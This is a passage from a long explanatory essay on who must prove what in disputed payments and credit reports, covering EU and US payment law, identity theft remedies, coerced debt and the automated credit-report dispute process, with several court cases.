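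The issuing bank could in principle have noticed that the chip and the terminal disagreed, because it received data from both. The banks whose cards the researchers tried approved the payments anyway. The attack did not work on British cash machines, which sent the PIN to the bank for checking, so it cannot explain Job's withdrawals or most other phantom withdrawals. But a shop receipt could read "PIN verified" when a thief had typed 0000. Criminals soon used the method. Ferradi and colleagues (2015), in *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results*, examined cards that French investigators had seized from a gang. The gang had fitted the device onto the cards themselves and spent nearly €600,000 in about 7,000 transactions.

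### European law on what a log proves

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), usually called PSD2, distinguishes authentication, in which the bank's system checks a card, PIN or login, from authorisation, in which the customer agrees to pay. Under Article 72, the bank must prove that it authenticated and accurately recorded a disputed payment and that no technical fault affected it. Even then, a record that someone used the card or login is "not necessarily" enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment or was grossly negligent, though the word "necessarily" means a court could still find the record sufficient in a particular case.

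Articles 73 and 74 determine who goes without the money and how much of it the customer can lose.

| | US debit card | US credit card | EU payment under PSD2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual limit on her loss | $50 | $50 | €50 |
| What can raise it | reporting late | nothing | fraud, intent or gross negligence |
| During the investigation | provisional credit if the bank needs more than ten business days | she withholds the disputed amount | refund by the end of the next business day, unless the bank suspects her of fraud |

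The customer does better in Europe on waiting but worse on carelessness, because gross negligence can cost her the entire sum. If a bank cannot show that she made the payment, it may argue that only someone with her PIN could have made it, so she must have left the PIN where a thief could find it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reasoned this way in 2004, before PSD2. It held that if a thief enters the right PIN soon after stealing a card, the customer presumably kept the two together, unless she can show that something else may well have happened. The bank can then use the log as evidence of carelessness. Article 72 is meant to prevent this by requiring the bank to produce supporting evidence.

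A new Payment Services Regulation would strengthen the rule, but it is not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved the text on 1 December, and a final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so customers could not rely on it before autumn 2028.

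The agreed text, which the Council of the EU circulated in April 2026, requires the bank to prove that a disputed payment was "authorised", whereas PSD2 uses the word "authenticated". Even strong customer authentication, which combines two independent checks such as a phone and a fingerprint, would not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. Before deciding against a customer, the bank would have to invite her to explain what happened. It could not treat her silence alone as proof, or expect information that she could not reasonably have. These provisions respond to the difficulty of proving that one did not do something.

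Under the text, a bank also bears the loss if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud but lets the payment through, unless the customer committed the fraud. The bank has to prove that it complied. Customers would have 18 months to report a payment, up from 13. The €50 limit and the exception for gross negligence remain.

### Where the protection fails

Congress placed the burden of proof on banks "in any action", meaning a lawsuit, but few people sue over a few hundred dollars, so nearly every dispute ends with the bank's own decision. McKenzie describes the bank as prosecutor, defendant and judge at once. Regulation E requires the bank to investigate, but a bank employee judges whether its evidence is good enough, and the bank must pay if it is not.

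*Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*, a 2021 article in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook, reported that examiners were still finding violations of the error-resolution rules, including banks that misapplied the liability limits. Larger amounts are at stake on Zelle, an instant-transfer service owned by a group of big US banks. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had reimbursed 38% of the money that customers disputed as unauthorised Zelle payments in 2023, down from 62% in 2019. Some of the rejected claims may have been false, so the figures do not establish how often the banks broke the law, but a rise in false claims alone would be hard pressed to explain so large a fall in four years.

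McKenzie explains that when a card is stolen, the bank can recover the refund from the merchant through a chargeback. Zelle has no merchant to charge, so the bank pays for the refund itself. Zelle puts reported fraud at 0.02% of transactions, which McKenzie calculates is roughly $240 million a year.

Banks are strictest with customers who were tricked into paying. In a common version, a caller claims to be from the bank's fraud department and persuades the customer to send money "to herself" by Zelle, after an accomplice has linked her phone number to an account the criminals control. Because she pressed send, the bank calls the payment authorised. McKenzie argues that Congress meant banks to absorb such losses, and compares the victim to someone who puts her card into a cash machine that thieves have fitted with a card reader. I think the banks have a stronger case than McKenzie allows,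 because Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one initiated by someone other than the consumer, and in this fraud the consumer initiated it. Banks have little excuse for refusing a refund when a thief steals her password and sends the money. The CFPB sued several large banks over Zelle fraud in late 2024 and dropped the case in early 2025.

Some refusals are harder to defend. In Chicago, people collecting for fake charities asked passers-by to tap a card or phone for a small donation, then charged them as much as $4,000. McKenzie, citing the *Chicago Tribune*, reports that some banks refused refunds because the victim had let the collector hold the device, relying on an exception in Regulation E for people who give someone else their card or login. Other banks claimed that the law applied only if there was a paper receipt. Banks often changed their minds once a journalist called.

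Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims who were deceived into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000. The sender's and recipient's banks each pay half, which gives the recipient's bank a reason to look more closely at who opens its accounts. Under the new EU regulation, a bank would have to refund a consumer deceived by a fraudster who posed as that bank through its own channels, such as a text message showing its name. The bank could refuse only if it proved that it had objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence. The Portugal Brief points out that a payment to a stranger who pretends on WhatsApp to be a relative would still count as authorised.

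The EU refund also depends on a police report, which few American victims of identity theft file. The requirement will probably exclude some honest victims, particularly those who feel ashamed that they believed the caller.

### Customers who deny their own purchases

Merchants have the opposite complaint, that customers order something, receive it and then tell the bank that they did not. The industry calls this "friendly fraud" or first-party fraud. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells fraud-detection software, reported in 2025 that first-party fraud made up 36% of the fraud its clients recorded in 2024, up from 15% in 2023. The category also includes people who borrow with no intention of repaying.

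The company has an interest in the problem looking large, and its clients decided which cases to count. The second point matters more, because a seller that cannot tell who placed an order also cannot tell whether a customer who denies placing it is lying. Some denials are honest mistakes, since a customer may not recognise the name on her statement or may have forgotten a subscription. McKenzie recalls a dispute in which a business's new bookkeeper did not recognise a charge for software. The business's chief executive wrote to say that the bookkeeper had disputed the charge by mistake, but the bank still ruled against the seller.

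Since 2023 Visa has let merchants defeat a fraud claim by showing at least two earlier payments on the same card that the customer never disputed as fraud, each between 120 and 365 days old. These payments must match the disputed one on two details, such as the delivery address and the login, and one must be the device or internet address. This should catch a customer who has bought from the same shop for months and then claims never to have heard of it. It would also defeat the claim of an honest mother whose son ordered a games console on her tablet, because the device, login and delivery address would all match.

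Even good evidence is of little use to a merchant when contesting the chargeback costs more than the sale was worth. McKenzie thinks it is rational for profitable software companies to accept such losses. A shop with thin margins may have to raise its prices instead, and its honest customers then pay for the false denials.

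## Identity theft and what a victim must produce to be believed

Like a shop that loses a chargeback, a lender often can't tell whether a woman is lying when she denies taking out a loan that carries her name, birth date and Social Security number. If a thief had used her debit card, her bank would have to prove that she made the payments. When a thief opens a new account in her name, she has to start the dispute herself, often with a company she has never dealt with. Under American law, she has to provide a sworn denial rather than proof, but companies differ in how much they accept on that basis.

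### From discovery to the block

Suppose a thief opens a credit card in a woman's name and spends $4,000. She may not find out for months. The Identity Theft Resource Center's 2026 report covers 6,188 people who contacted the center in the year to March 2026. Among victims of new-account fraud, 33% learned of the fraud from the company that issued the account, and 23% by checking their credit reports.

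A victim's first step is usually IdentityTheft.gov, a website of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. She describes the theft there and receives an identity theft report and standard letters to send to companies. The FTC does not investigate her story, but the report has credibility because lying in it is a crime. The Consumer Data Industry Association (2025), the credit bureaus' trade body, quotes the regulation, which requires as much detail as the victim can give and a valid report filed with a federal, state or local law enforcement agency. A police report also qualifies. Harrell and Thompson found that 24% of victims whose details were used only to open a new account went to the police, compared with 3% of those whose credit card was misused.

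She can then ask for a fraud alert, a notice to lenders to confirm an applicant's identity before granting credit. The bureau she contacts passes the alert to the other two, and it lasts a year, or seven years if she supplies an identity theft report. A freeze is stronger because it stops most new lenders from seeing her file, but she has to request it from each bureau and lift it whenever she wants to borrow. Both are free, but neither removes the thief's card from her file.

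Section 609(e) of the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles a victim to the lender's records of the thief's application and transactions, free and within 30 days of a written request. These records can serve as evidence, since the application may show a stranger's telephone number or an address where she has never lived. The lender may first demand proof of her identity, a police report and an affidavit, and it may refuse if it is not confident of her identity. She can't sue a lender that ignores her request, because Congress left enforcement of this right to regulators.

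To clear her credit file, she asks each bureau for a block under section 605B of the same Act. The U.S. Code's *Block of information resulting from identity theft* (2024) gives a bureau four business days to hide an entry once it has received:

- appropriate proof of her identity
- a copy of her identity theft report
- a list of the entries that resulted from the theft
- her statement that those entries do not relate to any transaction of hers.

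The bureau may refuse the block, or lift it later, if it reasonably determines that the consumer or the bureau made a mistake, that she misrepresented an important fact, or that she obtained goods, services or money from the transaction. It must tell her promptly if it does. When the bureau blocks information, it must notify the furnisher, which may not then sell the debt or send it to a collector.

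Section 605B is more generous than the invented Rule C, under which a denial started a check, because the bureau removes the entry first and needs a reason to restore it. The four days can stretch, however. The regulation gives a bureau 15 days to ask for more information about the report and about another 15 to decide whether to accept it, plus up to five more if the victim's answer arrives late. A victim who is about to buy a house could lose the purchase in that time.

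Few victims get a credit bureau to block a false entry. In the 2021 survey, 7% of victims contacted a bureau. Of those, 39% asked for corrections to their credit report (about 3% of all victims) and 7% gave the bureau a police report (about 0.5% of all victims). Most of the others had no false entry to remove, because the thief had used an existing account.

A sworn report may also fail to persuade the company that claims the money. Troutman Pepper Locke's *FCRA From Texas to the Tenth Circuit* (2026), a law firm's podcast transcript, describes a Mr Ward whose daughter used his Social Security number, his driving licence and doctored pay stubs to rent a flat in Texas. Ward said he had known nothing about it and supplied an FTC report and affidavit. The debt collector compared the identifying documents, found that they matched and kept the debt in his name. Because his daughter had used his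 real licence, the documents would have matched whichever of them had applied. The collector's better argument was that Ward admitted having given his daughter the licence earlier for other purposes.

### Mary Reyes and her credit card

A sworn denial is even less persuasive when the account really belongs to the victim. In August 2019, text messages alerted Mary Reyes to suspicious charges on her Citibank credit card. She called the bank the same day and identified more than $2,500 of purchases around Dallas and Fort Worth that she had not made. She still had the card, so she thought someone had copied it. Citibank cancelled the card but moved the charges to her new account. It later told her that she owed the money because the purchases had used the card's chip, which "cannot be duplicated".

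Reyes stopped paying, and Citibank reported the unpaid balance to all three credit bureaus. Her lawyer's letters to Equifax cited reports to three police departments and an FTC identity theft affidavit, but they gave the old account number, which no longer appeared in her file. Equifax still asked Citibank about the new account three times, and each time Citibank confirmed its own entry. In August 2020 a lender refused her a home improvement loan.

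Reyes sued Equifax over its investigation and lost. In *Reyes v. Equifax Information Services* (Judge Ramirez, 2025), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that a consumer who brings such a claim must first show that the entry was inaccurate. The account was Reyes's, the charges were on it and she had not paid them, so the entry described the account correctly. Whether she owed the money was a legal dispute between her and Citibank, and the court joined several others in holding that a bureau does not have to settle such disputes.

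The court did not decide what Reyes's affidavit proved. The affidavit appears in the opinion only in a quotation from her lawyer's letter. She had not sued under section 605B, so the judges never considered whether Equifax should have blocked the entry. That claim might have failed anyway, because her letters identified an account that was not in her file.

In *Sworn Truth, Ignored*, Rubinov (2025), whose law firm represents consumers, criticises the ruling. The Act requires bureaus to delete information they cannot verify, and Rubinov argues that a lender does not verify an entry by repeating it. He points out that Reyes risked prosecution if she lied, while Citibank faced no such risk for a careless confirmation. He also objects that the court has in effect excluded victims when a thief takes over an existing account, although Congress made no such exception.

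This criticism is partly mistaken. Rubinov writes that the court found Equifax's investigation reasonable, but the court never decided that question. He also treats the affidavit as enough for a block unless the bureau can show that it was false or misleading, although the bureau can refuse on other grounds. His objection to the word "legal" is stronger. Whether Reyes bought something in Dallas on a particular day is a question of fact, which footage from a shop's camera might settle. Equifax's lack of such footage is a reason to ask more of Citibank and the shops, not to call the entry accurate.

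The ruling also helps the lender by separating the debt from the credit report. Citibank would have had to prove that Reyes authorised the disputed purchases to make her pay for them, but it could report the debt without that proof. She lost the loan while the dispute was unresolved. She and Citibank eventually reached a confidential settlement.

### Typical losses and the worst ones

Reyes's case is far from typical. The most detailed official figures come from the Bureau of Justice Statistics' 2021 survey, published in October 2023. About 93,300 people aged 16 or older answered questions by telephone or in person between July and December. The overall response rate was only 46%, though the Bureau's own analysis found little or no resulting bias. The survey left out attempted thefts and people in prisons and hospitals. Its questions about time and distress covered only the most recent incident.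 Because the survey was redesigned, its results cannot be compared with those of earlier years.

Harrell and Thompson put the year's losses at $16.4 billion, much of which companies later reimbursed. Among victims who lost anything, the median loss was $200, but a few large thefts raised the mean to $1,160. By the time of the interview, 86% had resolved their credit and financial problems, more than half of them in a day or less. Victims who had new accounts opened in their names, and those who suffered several kinds of theft at once, fared much worse.

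| | Existing credit card misused | New account opened | Several kinds of theft, beyond existing accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 7.3 million | 0.8 million | 1.2 million |
| Median direct loss, before refunds | $200 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Mean loss among those left out of pocket | $460 | $1,900 | $1,200 |
| Mean hours spent, problem resolved | 2.6 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| Mean hours spent, problem still open | 4.8 | 12.5 | 17.1 |
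| Severely distressed | 5% | 18% | 20% |

Averages for all victims therefore mostly describe people whose bank noticed an odd payment and refunded it. In 2021, only 3% of victims had a new account opened in their name and suffered no other identity theft. That group may have grown. Javelin counts 5.4 million victims of new-account fraud in 2025, up from 4.2 million in 2024, out of 18 million victims of all kinds who lost $27.3 billion. Javelin's figures are not comparable with the official survey's.

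Of 147 victims who completed the Identity Theft Resource Center's financial survey, 31% could not pay their regular bills, 29% had been refused credit or loans, and 4% had gone bankrupt. Nobody who reported three or more such consequences had resolved their case. These figures show how severe the harm can be, but they do not measure how common it is among all victims. The respondents chose to contact the Center and answer its survey, and the worst cases appear more often among people who seek help.

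### Carrying proof of innocence

A thief who gives someone else's name to the police leaves that person with a criminal record. The Identity Theft Resource Center handled 200 cases of this kind, 4% of its misuse cases. In 34% of them the victim found out from the police, often at a traffic stop, and in 14% from a background check, often for a job. Such cases were especially common when victims named a brother or sister as the thief, making up 35% of those cases, perhaps because an officer is more likely to believe a sibling who looks like the photograph.

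When an impostor gives a victim's name to the police, the victim's bank statements don't show it, and section 605B doesn't correct the police or court records. In California, the victim can ask a judge for a declaration of factual innocence. The judge can rely on written statements and police reports, and grants the order if there is no reasonable cause to believe that the victim committed the offence. If the police took fingerprints at the arrest, they can compare them with the victim's at little cost, and a mismatch is strong evidence. If the impostor was given a traffic ticket, the police may have only a signature.

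A court order does not automatically reach every officer or every company that sells background checks. About a dozen states therefore issue an "identity theft passport", a card or certificate confirming that the holder is a victim. In Virginia, the Attorney General can issue one to someone with a court order clearing the false charge. The victim keeps it in the car to show police during a traffic stop. Some states, including Montana, let the police or a creditor decide whether to accept it.

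The passport helps people whom an officer might otherwise arrest, but they still have to correct the error themselves for as long as the bad record circulates. They have to apply for the passport, carry it and hope that the officer believes it. The Identity Theft File in the FBI's national crime database is a better-designed remedy. A victim registers through the police and chooses a password, and an officer who later looks up the name sees a warning and can ask for the password. The victim must still remember the password to prove their innocence, but the warning appears even if they aren't carrying the right document.

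In the Center's survey, 43% of people whose details someone had used to commit a crime reported suicidal thoughts, compared with about 10% of all respondents. The Center warns that the group of crime-related victims was small.

### Debts that a partner forces or forges

The law has most trouble with victims who took part in the transaction. "Coerced debt" is borrowing that one partner imposes on the other through abuse and control. An advocacy group's guide, the Center for Survivor Agency and Justice's *CFPB Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025), separates debts a partner runs up without the victim's knowledge from debts the victim agrees to under threat.

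If a man forges his wife's application, he has committed ordinary identity theft, and she should be able to get a block. But the Center reports that police often tell such women it can't be identity theft because they know or live with the person responsible. Creditors often demand a police report anyway, and only sometimes accept an FTC report instead.

If someone threatens a woman until she signs for a loan, the signature is real, so she can't honestly state that the loan was not her transaction. If the money went to her before it reached him, the credit bureau can also refuse to block the loan from her credit report on the ground that she received the money.

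In December 2024 the CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting Act (Regulation V); Identity Theft and Coerced Debt* announced that the agency would propose a rule to help victims of coerced debt. The Center and the National Consumer Law Center had petitioned it to count borrowing "without effective consent" as identity theft, and to stop credit bureaus from refusing these victims because they had received money or goods. The CFPB asked the public what documents a victim should have to produce, whether her own statement could be enough, and whether some circumstances should create a presumption of coercion.

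Industry groups objected mainly that the CFPB lacked the power to treat coerced debt as identity theft. The Act defines identity theft as fraud using another person's identifying information, and the Consumer Data Industry Association argued that a woman who borrows in her own name, even under threat, does not fit that definition. It also argued that bureaus are not courts, and that lenders should check for consent before they lend. Hulse (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, added that staff who now ask who made a transaction would have to judge what happened in a relationship. A victim might also think the debt had been cancelled when it had only been removed from her credit report. Credit unions, according to CU Times' *Credit Unions Warn CFPB of Unintended Consequences in Coerced Debt Rulemaking* (2025), worried about excessive burdens and interference with existing legal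 processes.

The objection about the definition is strong when a victim was forced to sign, but irrelevant when her signature was forged, because the Act already covers forgery. The suggestion that lenders should check for consent is less convincing, because an online application looks the same whether or not the applicant is being coerced. The CFPB also asked the public the harder question of whether a coerced debt predicts how the victim will handle credit once she is free of the abuser. If it doesn't, removing the entry would make her credit report more useful to lenders.

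Some states address the debt itself. The Association's letter describes a Connecticut law that requires a collector of unsecured card debt to stop collecting, investigate the claim of coercion and inform the original creditor. Credit bureaus can only hide a debt from credit reports, but this law brings the dispute to a company that can cancel it.

The federal proposal has stalled. It was still at its earliest stage in September 2025, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Spring 2025 Regulatory Agenda* (2025). Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Releases Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2026) then reported that the CFPB had placed it among its long-term actions, with no deadline. The CFPB's *Regulatory Agenda* (2026) uses that category for work it expects to take more than a year to produce any action.

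### False claims and the filters against them

Some people who owe money falsely claim identity theft to get the debt removed from their credit reports. Lenders call this "credit washing". A borrower who defaulted on $8,000 looks much safer once a bureau blocks the entry, and the next lender may charge too little or lend too much. The Consumer Data Industry Association reports that bureaus have received falsified police reports and fake FTC reports. It cites a 2019 FTC case against a credit repair operator that advised customers to file false identity theft reports.

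The practice clearly exists, but its scale is as hard to measure as that of friendly fraud, because a bureau that rejects a claim seldom learns whether the claim was true. The Association, whose members would benefit from stricter rules, calls the abuse "rampant".

When the FTC wrote the identity theft rules, it expected some abuse and allowed bureaus to consider signs of it, such as repeated filings or a pattern in the reports. According to the Association, the bureaus now look for characteristics of requests that are "more likely than not" to be false or to come from credit repair firms. That standard permits many mistakes. If 60% of the requests that fit a pattern were false, a bureau that rejected them all would turn away real victims in 400 of every 1,000 requests.

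Real victims often fit such patterns. About a quarter of the people who contacted the Identity Theft Resource Center had suffered two or more incidents, and 6% four or more, so these victims may have to file repeatedly. Many send the standard letters from the FTC's website, which makes their wording look copied. Victims of domestic abuse may rely on an advocate to write for them, which could trigger the kind of filter that apparently caught Rebecca Sheppard.

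The same suspicion has made it harder to complain to the regulator. The Association asked the CFPB to stop credit repair firms from misusing its complaint portal, National Mortgage News reported in *CFPB accused of siding with credit bureaus on complaints*. The portal now carries several pages of warnings instructing people to dispute an entry with the bureau and wait 45 days before complaining. The National Consumer Law Center's *Comments Opposing Changes to the CFPB Complaint Portal* argues that the warnings misstate the law and will deter people from complaining. A victim who needs a mortgage this month cannot wait 45 days, while a firm that sends thousands of complaints can schedule them around the delay.

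Bureaus have a commercial reason to refuse when in doubt, because lenders pay them for complete files, while a rejected victim costs them little unless she sues. The Association reasonably complains that four business days is too short for a full investigation, but section 605B lets a bureau block the entry first and lift the block later. While the block is in place, the lender can check which address received the card and who paid the early bills. The bureau has good grounds to restore the entry if the card went to the woman's home and she paid for it for two years, but if it went to a stranger's flat, her sworn statement was probably true.

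## Credit report disputes and how they are investigated

A credit bureau that grants an identity theft block hides the entry before investigating it. People whose request for a block fails, or whose wrong entry has another cause, have to file an ordinary dispute, and the entry usually stays on the report while the companies investigate. The Fair Credit Reporting Act still favours the consumer in principle, because the companies must delete anything they cannot verify. How much that helps depends on what they have to do before they can call an entry verified.

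### From a letter to a two-digit code

Suppose that in 2024 a woman's Equifax report listed a $900 store-card debt that she had paid off two years earlier. She posted a letter saying so, with a bank statement that showed the payment. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), a settlement with Equifax over its handling of disputes, describes how the company typically dealt with such letters:

1. An Equifax employee chose one or two numeric codes to describe the problem. The company's procedures steered staff towards a few common codes, and people who disputed online could choose from less than a quarter of the full list.
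2. Equifax sent the codes to the furnisher, in this case the store, through e-OSCAR, a system it owns jointly with three other credit bureaus. The form could also carry a short note and the woman's documents. The law allows five business days for this step.
3. The store replied with a two-digit code meaning that the entry was accurate, needed changing or should go. The form had no space to explain what the store had checked.
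4. Equifax's software kept, changed or deleted the entry to match the reply.
5. Equifax sent the woman an automatically generated letter with the result.

Equifax had 30 days to finish, or 45 if she sent more relevant information in the meantime. It processed about 765,000 disputes a month.

Two sections of the Act govern this exchange. Section 611 requires the bureau to carry out a reasonable reinvestigation free of charge, to consider everything relevant that the consumer submits, and to delete an item that proves inaccurate, incomplete or unverifiable. Section 623(b) covers the furnisher. The Tenth Circuit's *Ward v. National Credit Systems, Inc* (2026), the appeal ruling about the father whose daughter rented a flat in his name, lists the furnisher's duties. The furnisher must investigate, review what the bureau sent and report the result. If the entry is wrong, the furnisher must also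 tell the other bureaus. It must change, delete or permanently block an item that it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. The companies therefore bear the burden of proof, and if nobody can establish whether the woman paid the store, they should remove the entry.

The woman was right to write to the bureau, although the store was the obvious place to complain. She can sue a furnisher, such as the store, for a poor investigation only if the dispute reached it through a bureau. Furnishers also have a separate duty to report accurately, but only regulators and state officials can enforce it.

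### When "verified" means "repeated"

The store could have answered Equifax by looking at its own file. If it had never recorded the woman's payment, the file would still have shown $900 owing, and the store would have confirmed the debt in good faith. The Eleventh Circuit's *Milgram v. Chase Bank USA, N.A.* (2023) describes a bank that worked this way. When a dispute came from a credit bureau, a team at Chase checked whether the customer's date of birth, Social Security number and other details in its files matched the bureau's. If they matched, Chase verified the debt.

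This check can catch a mistake introduced between the furnisher and the bureau, such as a mistyped number or a debt attached to the wrong file, but not a mistake in the furnisher's own records or fraud by a thief who used the victim's real details.

The bureau could still have caught the store's error by reading the bank statement. But the CFPB found that in the vast majority of disputes, Equifax accepted the furnisher's answer without review, even when the consumer's documents contradicted it. The National Consumer Law Center's *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* compares the bureaus to a judge who always rules for the defendant.

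Equifax settled a few disputes itself based on a consumer's documents, but its rules for accepting them were narrow. A document generally needed the consumer's name, address and full account number, so a bank statement showing only the last four digits would have failed. Equifax did not publish these rules or tell people why it had rejected their evidence. Its staff never looked at most of the documents people submitted online.

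### Deleted errors that returned

Even if the woman won her dispute, the debt could return to her report. Equifax normally kept a hidden copy of a deleted entry so that its software could block the same debt if it was reported again. But the software required a nearly exact match, so the entry could reappear if the store sold the debt to a collector that reported it under its own name. In some cases Equifax had erased the entry completely, so the software had nothing to compare with a new report.

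By law, a deleted item may return only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the bureau must tell the consumer within five business days. The CFPB found that Equifax sometimes restored items without getting the certification or notifying the consumer. The woman would then have had to start the dispute again, and Equifax had no code for "you already deleted this". If she disputed the same item more than twice in 90 days, Equifax presumed that her later disputes were frivolous unless she sent something new, even when its own error had made them necessary.

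Some people could not tell from Equifax's responses whether their disputes had succeeded. One type of letter said both that Equifax had verified the disputed item as accurate and that it had deleted the item. Between February 2022 and May 2023, Equifax told about 250,000 people that an investigation was still under way when it had finished.

Equifax settled without admitting or denying these findings and paid a $15 million penalty. If it handled 765,000 disputes a month throughout the period the order covers, which began in October 2017, the penalty comes to about 23 cents per dispute, less than the cost of having an employee read one letter. The required changes will probably cost the company much more than the penalty. Equifax must question illogical replies from furnishers, look up earlier disputes before dismissing a repeated one, and recognise a deleted debt when a different company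 reports it.

### 171 workers and 38 million items

In a letter to the CFPB, House subcommittee chairman James Clyburn (2022) published figures that the three bureaus had supplied about their staff and results.

| 2021 | Equifax | Experian | TransUnion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed items | 36.2 million | 37.4 million | 37.9 million |
| Staff handling disputes | 1,040 | 730 | 171 |
| Items per worker | 35,000 | 51,000 | 222,000 |
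| Disputes sent to furnishers | 62% | 54% | 80% |
| Disputed details left unchanged | 53% | 48% | 51% |
| Items deleted | 5% | 5% | 24% |

If all 171 TransUnion workers had each spent 2,000 hours that year only on disputes, they could have given each item about 32 seconds. Some had other duties, so the true average was probably lower. No employee handled 222,000 items by hand, though, because software forwarded most disputes to furnishers and applied their replies. One letter can also dispute several items at once. An employee who opened a file may have spent several minutes on it, while many other items received no human attention at the bureau.

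Automation does the most damage when the consumer's documents contradict the furnisher's account, because a person has to read the documents to resolve the dispute. It is harmless when the furnisher admits the mistake, since software can delete an entry as well as a person can.

TransUnion had the fewest workers and deleted items about five times as often as the other two bureaus. A deletion can remove a true debt, so a higher deletion rate does not mean greater accuracy. The CFPB found that Equifax, after missing deadlines, sometimes deleted entries regardless of what the furnisher had said. TransUnion told ProPublica that it has since added staff, but would not say how many.

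### How many reports contain errors

The most careful estimate of credit report errors dates from a Federal Trade Commission study published in 2012. The agency recruited about 1,000 consumers, had a trained assistant review their credit reports with them, and encouraged them to dispute anything that looked wrong. According to the National Consumer Law Center, one in five had a verified error, and one in 20 had an error serious enough to get them denied a loan or charged more for one.

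The FTC counted an error as verified when a bureau changed the report after a dispute, so its result depended on the process it was studying. It missed a real error if the furnisher wrongly confirmed the information, and it counted a true debt as an error if the bureau deleted the debt because the furnisher never answered.

The non-profit Consumer Reports asked volunteers to check their own credit reports in 2021 and again in 2024. The National Consumer Law Center calls the results similar to the FTC's, although Clyburn gives the 2021 figure as one in three. Volunteers may have joined because they already suspected a mistake, and nobody confirmed what they found. The surveys suggest that errors are still common, but they cannot show whether the error rate has changed since 2012.

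### A daughter's card and an employee's theft

A consumer who thinks a furnisher's investigation was worthless can sue, but recent rulings require her to do much of the investigating herself. In July 2019 Khalilah Suluki applied to rent a flat and was turned down. Her credit reports showed a $562.47 balance on a Credit One card that she said her mother had opened in her name without permission.

The Second Circuit's *Suluki v. Credit One Bank, NA* (2025) describes how the bank investigated a credit report dispute. The credit bureaus sent the dispute to Credit One under code 103, which alleges that someone opened the account fraudulently. The bank's policy required at least two strong links before it held a customer responsible. Its investigators found that the Social Security number was Suluki's and that the address and telephone number had both been associated with her before. Someone had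 also made regular payments, which one investigator considered very unusual in identity theft. Suluki's mother had told the bank that she and her daughter opened the account together to build the daughter's credit.

As in Ward's case, matching details prove little when the suspected thief is a close relative. The court accepted that the family's conflicting statements left a real dispute about what had happened. But it ruled for Credit One, holding that even if the mother had acted without permission, no reasonable investigation would have led the bank to a different conclusion.

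The CFPB and the FTC had supported Suluki. The CFPB (2023) argued that a furnisher must delete whatever it cannot verify. The court answered that Credit One had enough evidence to verify the account. The disagreement is about the burden of proof. The Act's test is whether the furnisher can verify the entry, but the court also required Suluki to show that a better investigation would have exposed the error. If the available evidence cannot settle who opened an account, the consumer wins under the Act's test but loses under the court's added requirement.

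Courts have good reason to ask the second question before awarding damages, because otherwise people who really owed a debt could collect money for a bank's careless investigation. Suluki also weakened her case by leaving parts of the bank's affidavit blank and sending no identity theft report. She had tried to get one from the police, who told her they needed paperwork from Credit One first. Even if these are reasons to refuse her damages, they don't justify keeping a doubtful entry on her report.

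Shelly Milgram had much stronger evidence. She owned an interior design company in Florida, and her office manager secretly opened three credit cards in Milgram's name and paid some of the bills from the company's bank accounts. Milgram discovered this in 2016. The manager admitted the fraud to Chase by telephone and later pleaded guilty to crimes including identity theft. A state court recommended that the bureaus remove the negative entries. The other two card companies stopped reporting the debts, but Chase continued to hold Milgram responsible for about $30,000.

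Chase relied on "apparent authority", a rule that can bind a person to the acts of someone she never authorised if her own conduct made that person seem authorised. Money from Milgram's accounts had paid the bills, so Chase concluded she had appeared to approve the card. The Eleventh Circuit expressed no opinion on whether this was correct. It ruled for Chase because the conviction proved only that the manager had no actual authority, and Chase already knew Milgram was claiming that. Milgram had also not identified anything else Chase should have checked.

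The court's reasoning has a weak point. Apparent authority requires some representation by the principal, and the court pointed to "Milgram's automatic payments". But by the court's own account, Milgram had set up automatic payments only for her company's card, and the manager had paid the bills on the fraudulent one. If so, the payments that Chase used as evidence that Milgram had approved the fraudulent charges were themselves thefts by the manager.

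Judge Robin Rosenbaum agreed with the result but wrote that Chase was "a judge in its own cause". She suggested that someone in Milgram's position ask a court to declare that she does not owe the money, then take that ruling to the bureaus. A neutral judge would then decide the question, but the victim would have to sue once for the ruling and possibly again to have her credit report corrected.

### Disputes that courts call legal

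Courts have also narrowed what counts as an inaccuracy. Under the "legal dispute" doctrine, a bureau must correct a wrong balance but does not have to decide whether someone legally owes a debt. Mary Reyes lost her case against Equifax for this reason. The bureaus' trade association, CDIA (2024), told an appeals court that bureaus lack the ability and expertise to settle such questions, and that its members process more than 50 million updates a day. The National Consumer Law Center replies that judges invented the doctrine, and that the Act requires bureaus to delete anything they cannot verify, whatever the reason.

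Several courts now ask instead whether an error is "objectively and readily verifiable". The law firm McGuireWoods counts five federal appeals courts that use this test, while the Third Circuit has left the question open. A mistyped amount meets the test, and an error on a simple legal point can too, but an accusation does not if the companies could assess it only by deciding whom to believe.

Lower courts disagree about who must investigate whether a consumer took a disputed action. In a case that Orrick (2026) reports, a court held that a bureau did not have to determine whether someone had forged a consumer's signature. In another, which LexBlog describes, the court called it a purely factual question whether the plaintiff or someone else had activated a credit card, and thought the card issuer was in the best position to find out. The two results are consistent if the duty to investigate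 depends on who holds the evidence, since a card issuer has the activation record but a bureau has no specimen signature to compare.

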